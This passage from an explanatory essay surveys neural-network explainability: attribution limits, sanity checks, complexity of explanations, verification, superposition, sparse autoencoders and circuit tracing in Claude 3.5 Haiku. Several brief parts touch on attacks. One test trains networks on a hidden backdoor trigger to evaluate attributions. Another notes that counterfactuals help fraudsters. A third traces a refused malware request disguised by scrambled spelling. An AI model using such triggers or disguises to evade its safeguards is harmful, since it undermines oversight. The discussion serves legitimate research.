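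$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof uses a construction like the two networks above. For any behaviour near $x$ and any attribution value, Bilodeau and colleagues build a model that has both. They can therefore build a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution. The user reports "falling" with the same probability $h$ for each, so her specificity is at most $1 - h$ and her sensitivity is at most $h$.

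The theorem assumes that the input can vary in an interval around $x$, and that some of the baseline lies outside the part of that interval the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near $x$ with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Networks with ReLUs meet this second condition because each ReLU can add a bend, and a large enough network can reproduce any continuous function made of finitely many straight pieces.

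The theorem's guarantees cover a whole class of models, so they don't show that training often produces such awkward networks. Another result in the paper concerns averages over a very simple family of models. In one case, the model is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, the input is 1, and the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. The slope is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5. The attribution is $0.25a - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ exceeds 4. If $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope about 31 per cent of the time.

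To see what happens with trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues used five datasets of tables (on wine, credit, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three of images (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). For each dataset they trained 10 networks from different random starting points and explained the outputs on 20 test examples. They set two tasks:

- In the *recourse* task, the attribution had to show whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output.
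- In the *spurious feature* task, it had to show whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature, as a hospital might ask about a watermark on an X-ray.

They found the right answers by changing each feature in small steps, up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and running the network after each step. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The researchers suspect that networks for tables learn simpler functions, whose slopes are a better guide to behaviour further from the input.

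Some methods fall outside the theorem, though that alone is not evidence that they work. Plain gradients are linear but not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can reliably detect sensitivity if the neighbourhood is small enough. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but rejects completeness as too restrictive. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, has neither property because it uses its scores only to compare components.

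### Checking explanations against the model

An explanation of a trained network should at least change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, block by block from the output end, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Second, they trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95 per cent of them, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

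Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. *Guided backpropagation*, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, produced almost the same maps when the parameters were random. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without a trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks, because the method multiplies slopes by the input picture. But the signs of the attributions bore almost no relation to the original ones as soon as the top layers were random, which someone judging by eye would have missed.

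The results of these tests depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. Passing is also only weak evidence that a method is reliable, since gradients passed the 2018 tests but performed near chance on Bilodeau and colleagues' images.

Another common test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from a network that looks for security flaws in code. Deleting the fifth of the words ranked highest by gradients cut the score by 72 per cent, and Integrated Gradients gave the same result. Deleting a random fifth cut it by 88 per cent. A random choice can't be the best explanation, so the test must partly measure something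 else, probably the network's reaction to code with missing words.

LIME has a similar weakness, because it also learns from the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) cite a digit classifier that classified an image of pure noise with 91 per cent confidence in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*. If many of LIME's copies look like nothing in the training data, its explanation may mostly describe how the model handles unrealistic inputs. Someone could also exploit this weakness to disguise a biased model. Qiu and colleagues propose giving these unfamiliar copies less weight.

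He and colleagues avoid deletion in one of their tests. They gradually train a network to respond to a hidden trigger, such as a small patch on an image, and save copies of the network along the way. A faithful explanation should give the patch more weight as the response grows. In their illustration, the correlation between the patch's weight and the network's response was 0.98 for gradients and 0.61 for LIME. Integrated Gradients also did well in the new tests, although every method had scored poorly in deletion tests on complex data.

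### Defining the task and querying the model

Integrated Gradients can be good at locating a trigger and still fail at recourse, because finding the pixels a network relies on is different from predicting what happens if one of them gets brighter. A defender of SHAP can make a similar reply to the theorem. Shapley values correctly divide the gap between this output and the average output among the input features. If income is the only feature and an applicant's score equals the average, income's Shapley value should be zero. I think this reply is fair, but a lender who accepts it can't use the zero to tell the applicant that a higher income would make no difference.

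Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model on the inputs that the task is about. In the one-feature example, raising the applicant's income from 0.5 to 0.55 gives scores of 0.6, 0.625 and 0.575 under the flat, rising and falling models, so one extra run distinguishes them, which no complete attribution could do.

Querying can also come with a guarantee if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and an auditor wants to know whether one feature can change the output by 0.01 somewhere within a range of 0.05. If it can, the output must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of that range. Each randomly chosen query then has at least a one in five chance of exposing the effect, so 11 queries will expose it at least 91 per cent of the time. The number of queries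 needed rises steeply when features act together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at about 20,000 for a detection rate above 90 per cent.

That is practical for a small classifier. But the auditor needs permission to run the model that often, which a refused applicant rarely has. For a large network, the known limit on how fast the output changes may also be too loose to help. The answer covers only the range she chose to search.

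### Attribution for language models

An analyst explaining a language model's behaviour has to choose an output and a set of input features before choosing a formula. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the options. The output might be the probability of one token, the probability of a whole reply, or whether the answer is correct. The features might be tokens, sentences or entire documents in the prompt.

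Recent tests suggest that attributions can find tokens that matter to a model's output. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that is far smaller than current frontier models. On a faithfulness score based on masking tokens, Integrated Gradients scored 61.6 for reading-comprehension questions, compared with 1.8 for randomly chosen tokens. Its lead was narrower for factual recall (14.6 against 8.6) and for judging film reviews (11.1 against 1.5). Because the paper proposes a rival method, there was little reason to inflate these scores.

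Such scores partly depend on how the test treats the prompt. Deleting tokens can produce text unlike anything in the training data, so many tests substitute neutral tokens, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Some tests keep each token with a probability that depends on its attribution, which favours methods that give high scores to everything. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by making every method keep the same expected amount of the prompt. Even then, some methods pick out a few tokens that are enough to support the answer, while others spread their scores widely.

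Evidence is weaker about direction, which Ben needs to know if he wants to apply again. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined 116 features inside a language model, meaning patterns in its internal activity rather than tokens in the prompt. The researchers steered each feature and compared the effect with its SHAP attribution. The correlation for importance was only 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the type of classifier SHAP was explaining, and they found no significant relationship for direction. The weights of a linear classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

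The amount of computation required is a further obstacle. Krishna and colleagues could compute exact Shapley values for COMPAS because its seven features have only 128 combinations of present and absent, whereas a prompt of 100 tokens has about $10^{30}$.

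## How much computation an exact explanation takes

Trying all $10^{30}$ combinations of 100 tokens would take far too long, but there might be a quicker method, just as a satnav finds the shortest route across a country without trying every route. *Computational complexity theory* studies when such methods exist, based on how the number of steps in the best possible algorithm grows with the size of the problem. For 100 features, the algorithm needs about 10,000 steps if the number of steps grows as the square of the number of features, but about $10^{30}$ if it doubles with every extra feature.

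Theorists sort yes-or-no questions into classes:

- *P* contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.
- *NP* contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A completed sudoku proves that the puzzle has a solution, even if finding it took all day.
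- *coNP* contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. If the question is whether a network refuses every applicant under 18, one 17-year-old whom it accepts settles the matter.
- $\Sigma_2^p$, on the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, contains questions of the form "is there a move that works against every possible reply?" P is at the bottom of this hierarchy, and NP and coNP are on the first level.

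Another class, *#P*, covers counting problems, such as finding how many solutions a puzzle has. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of NP. Nearly all theorists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it, so hardness results depend on this assumption.

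### Four questions about one output

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies four questions about models whose features are all on or off. The lender's points table gives 30 points for a steady job and 20 for a clean repayment record, subtracts 10 for an existing loan, and requires 40 to pass. If no applicant has more than one existing loan, its features are also all on or off, and the table is small enough that the four questions can be answered by hand. Carla has a job, a clean record and a loan, so she scores exactly 40 and gets the money.

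- *Minimum change required*: can changing at most $k$ features flip the output? For Carla one change is enough, because without the job she would score 10.
- *Check sufficient reason*: do certain features fix the output, whatever values the others take? Carla's job and clean record do, since together they give her at least 40 points with or without the loan.
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: do any $k$ features fix the output? For Carla the answer is yes if $k$ is 2 and no if $k$ is 1.
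- *Count completions*: if only some features are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a "yes"? For an applicant with a steady job, it is two out of four.

The lender's points table is a *perceptron*, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold. A *decision diagram* tests features one at a time along branching paths, and in the kind that Barceló and colleagues study, no path tests the same feature twice. Decision trees are a special case. The table shows how hard each question is for perceptrons, these decision diagrams and networks with ReLUs.

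| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

To find the fewest feature changes that alter a perceptron's output, an algorithm ranks the features by how strongly each supports the current output, then flips them in order, strongest first, until the output changes. This works because no feature's contribution depends on another's. For a decision diagram, an algorithm starts at the ends of the paths and works backwards, counting the changes needed to reach each end.

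Networks are at least as hard as the other models on every question. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, which many people regard as the standard transparent model. Barceló and colleagues also compare networks of different depths, using a finer classification of difficulty and restricting the weights somewhat. Under a further unproven assumption, finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

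### Turning a logical formula into a network

Networks are hard to explain because ReLUs can compute logical operations. When the inputs are 0 or 1, $\max(0,\, 1 - x)$ computes "not $x$", and the second hidden unit of the staircase's sum network, $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$". These two operations are enough to build any logical formula, so we can quickly turn a formula into a network that computes it.

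Barceló and colleagues use this to prove that minimum change is NP-complete for networks. They start from *vertex cover*, a problem already known to be NP-complete. Imagine a museum where a guard at a junction can watch every corridor that meets there. The problem is to decide whether $k$ guards can watch all the corridors. Suppose there are three corridors, joining A to B, B to C and C to D, and let $x_A$ be 1 if there is a guard at A, and so on. This network checks whether the guards cover everything:

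$$a_{AB} = \max(0,\, 1 - x_A - x_B), \quad a_{BC} = \max(0,\, 1 - x_B - x_C), \quad a_{CD} = \max(0,\, 1 - x_C - x_D),$$
$$f = 1 - a_{AB} - a_{BC} - a_{CD}.$$

Each hidden unit outputs 1 if nobody is watching its corridor and 0 otherwise. The network's output is 1 if the guards cover every corridor, and 0 or less if they miss any. With no guards it is −2, which counts as a "no". The smallest change that turns this into a "yes" is the smallest sufficient set of guards, which here is two, for example at B and C. A fast algorithm for minimum change would therefore solve vertex cover quickly for every museum, and so every other problem in NP. This network has only one hidden layer, so the difficulty arises even in shallow networks.

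### Counterfactuals and attacks

Ben's counterfactual explanation for his refused loan was the smallest change to his application that would have got it approved. A fraudster who wants a bad application approved is looking for the same kind of change. Both need the nearest input for which the model gives a different output. If distance is the number of altered features, finding that input is the minimum-change question. Barceló and colleagues mention earlier work on decision diagrams that studied this question under the name "robustness". Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) also note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that finding the fewest features whose alteration can flip an output is the same as finding the nearest counterfactual under this measure of distance.

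The two uses differ in which changes they allow. Ben needs a change he can actually make, such as repaying his debts on time. The fraudster prefers one that doesn't require changing the facts, and someone attacking an image classifier wants one that nobody will notice. These restrictions narrow the search, but it remains the same kind of problem. The same counterfactual can also serve both uses. If a lender gives one with every refusal, an applicant can either make the change it describes or falsify it.

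Finding the smallest change that flips the model's output is hard, but that doesn't protect the lender much, because a fraudster can use any change that works and can check one by running the model once. Proving that no small change works is harder, because the proof has to cover every allowed input. Proving that a reason is sufficient involves the same difficulty. Carla's job and clean record are sufficient only if no change to her other features can flip the output, so proving that they are sufficient also proves that the output is robust to those changes.

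### Verifying a network

*Formal verification* means proving that no input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. At any input, each ReLU is either active, passing its value on unchanged, or inactive, giving zero. Once a verifier assumes which ReLUs are active, the network becomes linear, and the *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can check that case. But $n$ ReLUs can be active or inactive in up to $2^n$ combinations.

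The staircase's sum network has only two ReLUs, so a person can prove by hand that its output never exceeds 1 for any switch settings between 0 and 1. Let $s$ be the sum of the inputs. Since $s$ is never negative, the first hidden unit always outputs $s$, which leaves two of the four cases to check. If the second unit is inactive, $s$ is at most 1 and the output is $s$. If it is active, $s$ is at least 1 and the output is $s - 2(s - 1) = 2 - s$, which is at most 1.

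Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, is also designed to avoid unnecessary cases. It builds the ReLUs into the simplex method and delays splitting into cases for as long as it can (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allows about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases, but many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter. The team proved, for example, that a network would always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

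Verifiers have improved quickly since then. Many now save time by calculating bounds on the output instead of its exact range, although bounds that are too loose can fail to prove a true claim. Even so, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes current techniques as limited for state-of-the-art models.

### Finding a circuit

Researchers can look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour by itself, instead of looking for the input features behind an output. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of this search in multilayer perceptrons, which language models also contain. In one version, the task is to find a circuit with at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input.

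Many of these versions are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and some are hard for $\Sigma_2^p$. Using shallow networks doesn't generally make them easier. In many cases, accepting a circuit that exceeds the smallest one by up to a fixed number of neurons doesn't either.

Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier goal, a *quasi-minimal* circuit. Such a circuit works and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, though other neurons may be superfluous. Removing a network's neurons one by one, in any order, must break it at some point, because the whole network works and the empty one doesn't. An algorithm can find such a point, and so a quasi-minimal circuit, by repeatedly halving the ordered list of neurons, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons.

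Hadad and colleagues use an example with six parts to show that "minimal" can be misleading. The network combines the outputs of its parts by exclusive-or, and the result always equals the input $x_2$. One part outputs $x_2$, and two others both output $x_1$. These three form a working circuit, because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. The circuit is minimal in the sense that removing any one part breaks it, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a smaller circuit that works.

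They then used a verifier to find circuits whose outputs provably stay close to the network's for every input in a small region around each example. For comparison, they ran the same search but tested the circuits only on sampled inputs. The circuits' parts were neurons for the handwritten digits. For the other datasets, the parts were *filters*, small pattern detectors that the network applies across the whole image.

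| Dataset | Average parts per circuit, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that stayed close throughout | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 13 / 16 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16 / 19 | 47% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 29 / 30 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 6 / 7 | 10% | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits were only slightly larger. These results are a good reason to use proofs on small vision models, although the proofs took about 2,000 times as long as sampling for the digits and more than 10,000 times as long for the photographs.

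### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Complexity results usually concern problems that a computer could solve with enough time. In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) ask whether any algorithm can solve a problem. They treat verifiably correct results as a basis for trustworthiness and consider inputs that can be any real number, such as a length or a voltage.

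A computer can only read a real number through better and better approximations. Suppose a lender approves scores of at least 0.6, and every approximation of an applicant's score so far is consistent with exactly 0.6. The program can't approve her yet, because the true score might be slightly lower. If the score is exactly 0.6, no approximation will ever rule that out. Boche and colleagues prove that no algorithm can classify every input correctly if two of the classes contain inputs arbitrarily close to each other.

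They also prove that for any training algorithm and any number of examples, there is a network that the algorithm can't recover, whichever examples of that network's behaviour it receives.

Both problems disappear if the inputs and parameters are whole numbers, or decimals with a fixed number of places. A classifier with a limited input range then has finitely many possible inputs, and a program could store the right answer for each. But when the original problem isn't computable, no algorithm can determine for every input whether rounding changed the answer.

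Boche and colleagues conclude that legal requirements such as transparency and a right to explanation may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware in some settings. This seems a strong conclusion to base on inputs at the exact boundary between classes. The lender can base its rule on scores rounded to two decimal places. A carmaker can't redefine the distance to the car in front, but it can have the car brake early enough that tiny errors don't matter. Boche and colleagues also say that their notion of trustworthiness is strict and that others are easier to apply.

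The finite case isn't necessarily practical either, because even for small black-and-white images the stored list would be far too long for any computer.

### Typical networks and approximate answers

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Minimum change is hard because some networks encode difficult museums, and nobody trains a network to do that. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for properties that better predict how hard a model is to explain in practice. The aircraft networks were much easier to verify than one would expect from their $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases.

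Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because so little is known about interpretability problems. This kind of analysis shows which questions an algorithm can answer without further assumptions about the network. They also cite experiments in which existing methods found unfaithful circuits, as a sign that real problems are at least as hard as the analysis implies. This is weak evidence, because a poor search method could also fail on an easy problem.

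Simple models can also be hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that combining two linear models can make explanations intractable, while combining a few decision trees does not. Suppose one linear model outputs "yes" if an applicant's points total at least 1,000,000, the other outputs "yes" if they total at most 1,000,000, and approval requires both. Finding an applicant who would be approved then means finding features whose points add up to exactly 1,000,000. This is the *subset sum* problem, which is NP-complete if the numbers can be large. So a single linear model with a million weights, which Søgaard counts as opaque, can be easier to explain than a combination of two much smaller ones.

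An approximate answer can be useful unless it has to rule out rare exceptions. Running a network on 10,000 random completions shows how often its output stays the same when some features are fixed and the rest vary. The resulting percentage is accurate to within about one point, however many features there are. But if one completion in $2^{100}$ flips the output, random sampling will almost certainly miss it. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm for neural networks can estimate the number of completions that give a particular output to within any chosen percentage of the true count, although one exists for perceptrons. A reason that holds 99 per cent of the time may be good enough for Ben, but it is little use against a fraudster who is searching for the exceptions.

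Another compromise is to explain the model's average behaviour on a fixed dataset. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues show that, even for a neural network, an algorithm can quickly find a set of features that is sufficient on average and would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. The corresponding problem for a single prediction is still NP-hard. On average over the dataset, knowing more features never makes the output less predictable, so the algorithm can safely discard features one at a time. For a single applicant, knowing an extra feature can make the output less predictable, because that feature may suggest the wrong output.

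These results show that a fast, exact method for every network is very unlikely, but they do not establish deep opacity in Müller's sense. With a finite number of inputs, a long enough search would answer all four of Barceló and colleagues' questions, and a network may have a short explanation that is merely hard to find.

A guarantee for a dataset can also fail on other inputs. The preprint *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves that checking whether a system can do without one input variable is coNP-complete for systems described by compact logical circuits. Simas also studied a decision tree that classifies digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out images, but 15 were needed to preserve every prediction on all 4.3 billion possible inputs. He didn't have to try every input because each leaf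 of the tree gives one prediction for a whole box of inputs, so he only had to compare boxes. A ReLU network also divides its inputs into regions, each with its own linear formula, but with 300 ReLUs there could be up to $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs to consider.

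## Reading the computations inside a large network

Going through a network's linear regions one at a time ignores any organisation that training may have given the network. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain a network by identifying the variables and computations inside it. They hope to find parts that they can treat as Durán and Formanek's programmer treats her adding circuit. Some early results were encouraging. In 2015 and 2016, researchers went through language networks by hand and found hidden units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

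### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Researchers also call a hidden unit a *neuron*, and its output on a given input its *activation*. Neurons that respond to only one thing, like the bracket counter, seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Most neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Here "feature" means a property that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French", and not what it meant for loan applications. Researchers usually assume that the network stores each feature as a direction in the space of activations.

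Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to record three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about law and whether it is in verse. The best it can do is to spread the three directions evenly around a circle:

$$d_1 = (1,\; 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\; \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\; -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

If $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the strengths of the three features, the two neurons hold $h = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3$. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results. For French this gives

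$$d_1 \cdot h = a_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_3.$$

The last two terms are *interference* from the other features. A ReLU can remove interference that pushes a reading below zero:

| Text | Two neurons | Readings (French, law, verse) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

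A feature present on its own comes through perfectly, two present together come through at half strength, and a text with all three, such as a French poem about law, looks the same as a text with none. If each feature is independently present in 1 per cent of texts, two or more coincide in only about 3 texts in 10,000, but if each is present in half of all texts, they coincide half the time. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), superposition works only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active, and the network's task tolerates some interference. The paper adds that safety-critical features may need directions with less interference. Training only reduces the loss, so it doesn't provide such directions for the sake of safety.

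The table also shows why a single neuron's activation can be ambiguous. The first neuron is positive for French and negative for both law and verse, so an activation of −0.5 could mean law or verse. Real layers are much wider, and in 10,000 dimensions two random directions typically overlap by about 0.01 instead of 0.5. A layer can therefore hold many more features than it has neurons, although small overlaps can add up.

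The clearest evidence for superposition comes from small networks trained on artificial data, including one with five features and two dimensions. A polysemantic neuron in a large model is weaker evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such neurons also appear when there are as many dimensions as features but the features' directions don't line up with the neurons. For example, two features stored along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) each affect both neurons, but a later layer can read either feature without interference.

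### Sparse autoencoders

In the worked example the three directions were given. Nobody knows the directions in a trained language model, and a *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to learn them from recordings of the first network's activations. It turns an activation vector $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $a$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from the list:

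$$a = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i,$$

with every direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$ held to a length of 1. The first term punishes inaccurate copies and the second punishes using many features. Both terms are necessary. In the example, the activations (1, 0) equal one unit of French, but they also equal two units of French plus one each of law and verse, because the three directions add up to zero. The copies are equally accurate, and the penalty favours the first because its strengths add up to 1 instead of 4.

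The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best value for a lone feature whose true strength is 1 is 0.9, because lowering the value that far reduces the penalty by more than it increases the copying error. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) introduces a variant designed to reduce side effects of this kind.

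A sparse autoencoder's features are the directions it learned. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, which can mislead them even in arithmetic. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could discover the mistake because they had plotted the feature's activation for every pair of two-digit numbers. No such complete plot exists for a feature that seems to be about refusing requests.

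The directions may also be wrong. There is no list of a language model's true features to compare them with, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders recovered 9 per cent of those features. Artificial data may be harder or easier for them than a real model's activations, but the result shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features.

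Barez and colleagues list further faults, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. More specific features can also take over some of a general feature's cases, so that the general one activates only for something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

### Tracing one output

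To explain an output, researchers need to identify a network's features and also learn how those features affect each other. Language models are *transformers*, which alternate between two kinds of layer. *Attention* layers move information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. Both kinds read from the *residual stream*, a list of numbers at each position, and add their results to it.

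Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what an MLP will output from what the MLP receives, and a feature in one layer can contribute to the output of every later MLP. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features and the predicted MLP output are

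$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training again balances accuracy against the number of active features.

Swapping the transcoder in for the MLPs produces a *replacement model*, which the researchers can then adapt to a single prompt in two ways. They add a correction wherever the transcoder's prediction was off, so that the final output matches the original exactly. They also freeze the attention layers, which means that each position keeps looking at the same earlier positions as it did in the original run. The direct effect of one feature $s$ on another feature $t$ then becomes a simple product of its activation and a fixed weight:

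$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

An *attribution graph* shows these effects as arrows from the prompt's tokens, through the features, to the output token. If a feature receives 1.2 from one arrow and 0.3 from another, its total input is 1.5, and 80 per cent of that came from the first arrow. Because the direct effects add up, the researchers avoid most of the choices between formulas that gave Ana's loan score several explanations. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it to about a tenth of its features and other nodes. The pruned graph typically loses 20 per cent of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

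Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out the state first or by recalling a similar sentence, and the graph contained both routes. In the first route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

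A graph describes the replacement model, not Claude itself, so the researchers tested this account on Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave completions that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This last result would be hard to explain unless something in the model represented the state in question.

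To add 36 and 59, the network used one set of features to work out the final digit and others to estimate the sum, then combined the two to get 95. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the right tens digit but the final digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so this explanation is close but incomplete.

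These cases bear on Boge's claim that what a deep network has learned is opaque in a distinctive way. Some internal variables match concepts that people already have, such as Texas, and for those the remaining difficulty is mostly one of quantity, as Søgaard would expect. But researchers also have to add corrections to each graph, and nobody knows what these represent, so Boge's view could still be right.

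### What the graphs leave out

The corrections are large. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, where zero would be a perfect copy. For a small 18-layer model, the error with 10 million features was 11.5 per cent. Without corrections, the small model's replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of prompts, in a test that excluded easy prompts. In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues describe as representative, 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the rest came from corrections with no known cause.

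The graphs explain less when the prompt is unusual. In one test, the model refused a request for malware written with scrambled capitals and spelling. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was correction, and the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal. Someone investigating an attack would want an explanation for this kind of input.

Freezing attention also means that the graphs don't show why the model attended to particular parts of the text. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the key step, in which attention picked out the word that had followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option without explaining how the model identified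 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to the graphs.

A larger transcoder copies the model better, but its features become more specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. They worked around this by grouping related features by hand, which takes time and relies on their judgement.

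The replacement can also behave differently from the original under changes it wasn't trained on. When the researchers altered a feature in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Testing a short link in a graph is therefore much safer than relying on a long chain of links.

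Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even these show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to work through the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph explains one output token, so at three hours per graph, a 1,000-token reply would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

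Other groups have taken up the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Automation could reduce the hours the method takes, but it wouldn't by itself explain the corrections.

### A practical test at Google DeepMind

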